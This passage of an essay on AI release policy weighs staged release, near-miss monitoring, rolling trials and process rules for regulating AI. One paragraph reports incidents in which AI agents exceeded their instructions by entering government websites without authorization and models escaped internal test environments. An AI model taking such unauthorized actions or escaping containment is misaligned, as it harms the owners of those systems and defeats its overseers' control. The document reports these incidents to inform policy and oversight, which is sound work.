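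Defenders of measurement after release reply that releasing a model in stages limits the damage and that near misses give earlier warning. Both points have some merit. If a model seriously harms 1 in 10,000 users, it would harm about one person in a first stage of 10,000, but 100,000 people if released immediately to a billion. Near misses are more common than harms, so they can reveal a risk sooner. Suppose one in 100 near misses ends in harm. If 10,000 users have no near misses, the highest plausible rate of harm is 3 in a million. If we knew only that none of them were harmed, it would be 3 in 10,000.

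Near misses have already delayed releases. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. It paused training of its most advanced models and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). In November, Anthropic delayed a new model by six weeks and limited its own employees' use of it because it wanted better safeguards against misuse and unauthorized actions such as hacking (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in was one of several cases that year in which models escaped from internal test environments. Harm can therefore begin before outside users get access, so internal use needs limits too. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not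 satisfied by January, so the company is judging its own progress.

The reply fails when the early users are unlike the later ones. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and its chief executive reportedly told staff that the US government would approve access customer by customer (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Approved customers may find ordinary faults, but they are the least likely to try to build a weapon. Near misses help only if people recognise and report them, and nobody can know how many precede a harm that has never happened. Some harms also appear only at scale, such as when millions of programmers copy the same security flaw from one model. And a small first stage doesn't protect against a single event that could kill a million people, because one user is enough to cause it. Evidence about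 harms like these has to come from red teaming and uplift studies before release, even though those tests are imperfect.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

A different objection is that trials take so long that their results describe models nobody uses any more. One answer is to reuse the study design, keeping the same sites, outcome measures and approvals and changing only the model. Another is a rolling trial, in which new participants keep joining and researchers randomly assign them to the current version, the previous one or no AI. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Rosenthal and others for clinical AI, in which developers update a model under the rules of a continuing trial instead of testing one frozen version.

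Every result should include the model version, so that readers can judge which parts are out of date. An error rate may change with the next release, but a finding that clinicians ignore most of an assistant's alerts may last longer because it is partly about clinicians.

Comparing each version only with the one before is easier, because nobody has to go without AI. IDinsight suggests adding the gains from these comparisons to the effect found in the original trial, but acknowledges that this requires strong assumptions. Suppose an AI tutor raised test scores by 10 points and two upgrades each added 2. The total gain is 14 points only if pupils without the tutor would still score the same as before. If better textbooks have since raised those pupils' scores by 3 points but don't help pupils who have the tutor, the tutor's advantage is 11 points.

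Errors accumulate too. If each comparison has a margin of error of 2 points, the sum of five has a margin of about 4.5 (2 × √5), so researchers need a fresh group without AI from time to time. METR's failed second trial shows how hard it can be to recruit one. A rolling trial also can't speed up an outcome that takes years, but it can measure the effect of long-term access to whatever version is current, which is closer to what most users experience.

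### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticize, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Their worry is reasonable, because a badly designed rule can keep a useful medical tool from patients for years, and governments seldom repeal rules quickly. They also called for incident reporting and monitoring, so they weren't arguing for doing nothing.

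Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure and has already happened. Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Because process rules produce evidence, a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them, even when it is also a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. The researchers list 15 process rules. When they compared seven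 jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU fully required developers to report on their systems' use and effects after release.

Both sides want more monitoring, so they disagree less than you would think from their slogans. They differ over whether a developer should have to produce evidence of safety before wide release. Process rules alone don't settle that, and a compulsory trial would cost far more than the paperwork that Casper and colleagues mostly have in mind.

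Whether to delay a release to gather evidence depends on the benefits lost by waiting and on how likely and how severe a hidden flaw is. Suppose a health chatbot would prevent 200 deaths a month, and a three-month trial would reveal any hidden flaw that would otherwise kill 10,000 people. Waiting would allow 600 deaths that the chatbot would have prevented, so it saves lives on average only if the chance of such a flaw is above 600 ÷ 10,000, or 6%. If the flaw would kill 10 million, waiting is worthwhile at any chance above 0.006%. Requiring evidence first therefore makes most sense for severe, irreversible harms, while staged release with monitoring is usually enough for harms that a developer can quickly detect and undo.

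Nobody knows these probabilities well, and someone who puts the chance of a flaw at 1% will disagree with someone who puts it at 10% about whether to wait. They could still agree beforehand on what to do in response to a particular result, such as halting a release if an uplift study can't rule out a doubling of novices' success. Someone other than the developer would need to decide whether the study met that condition.
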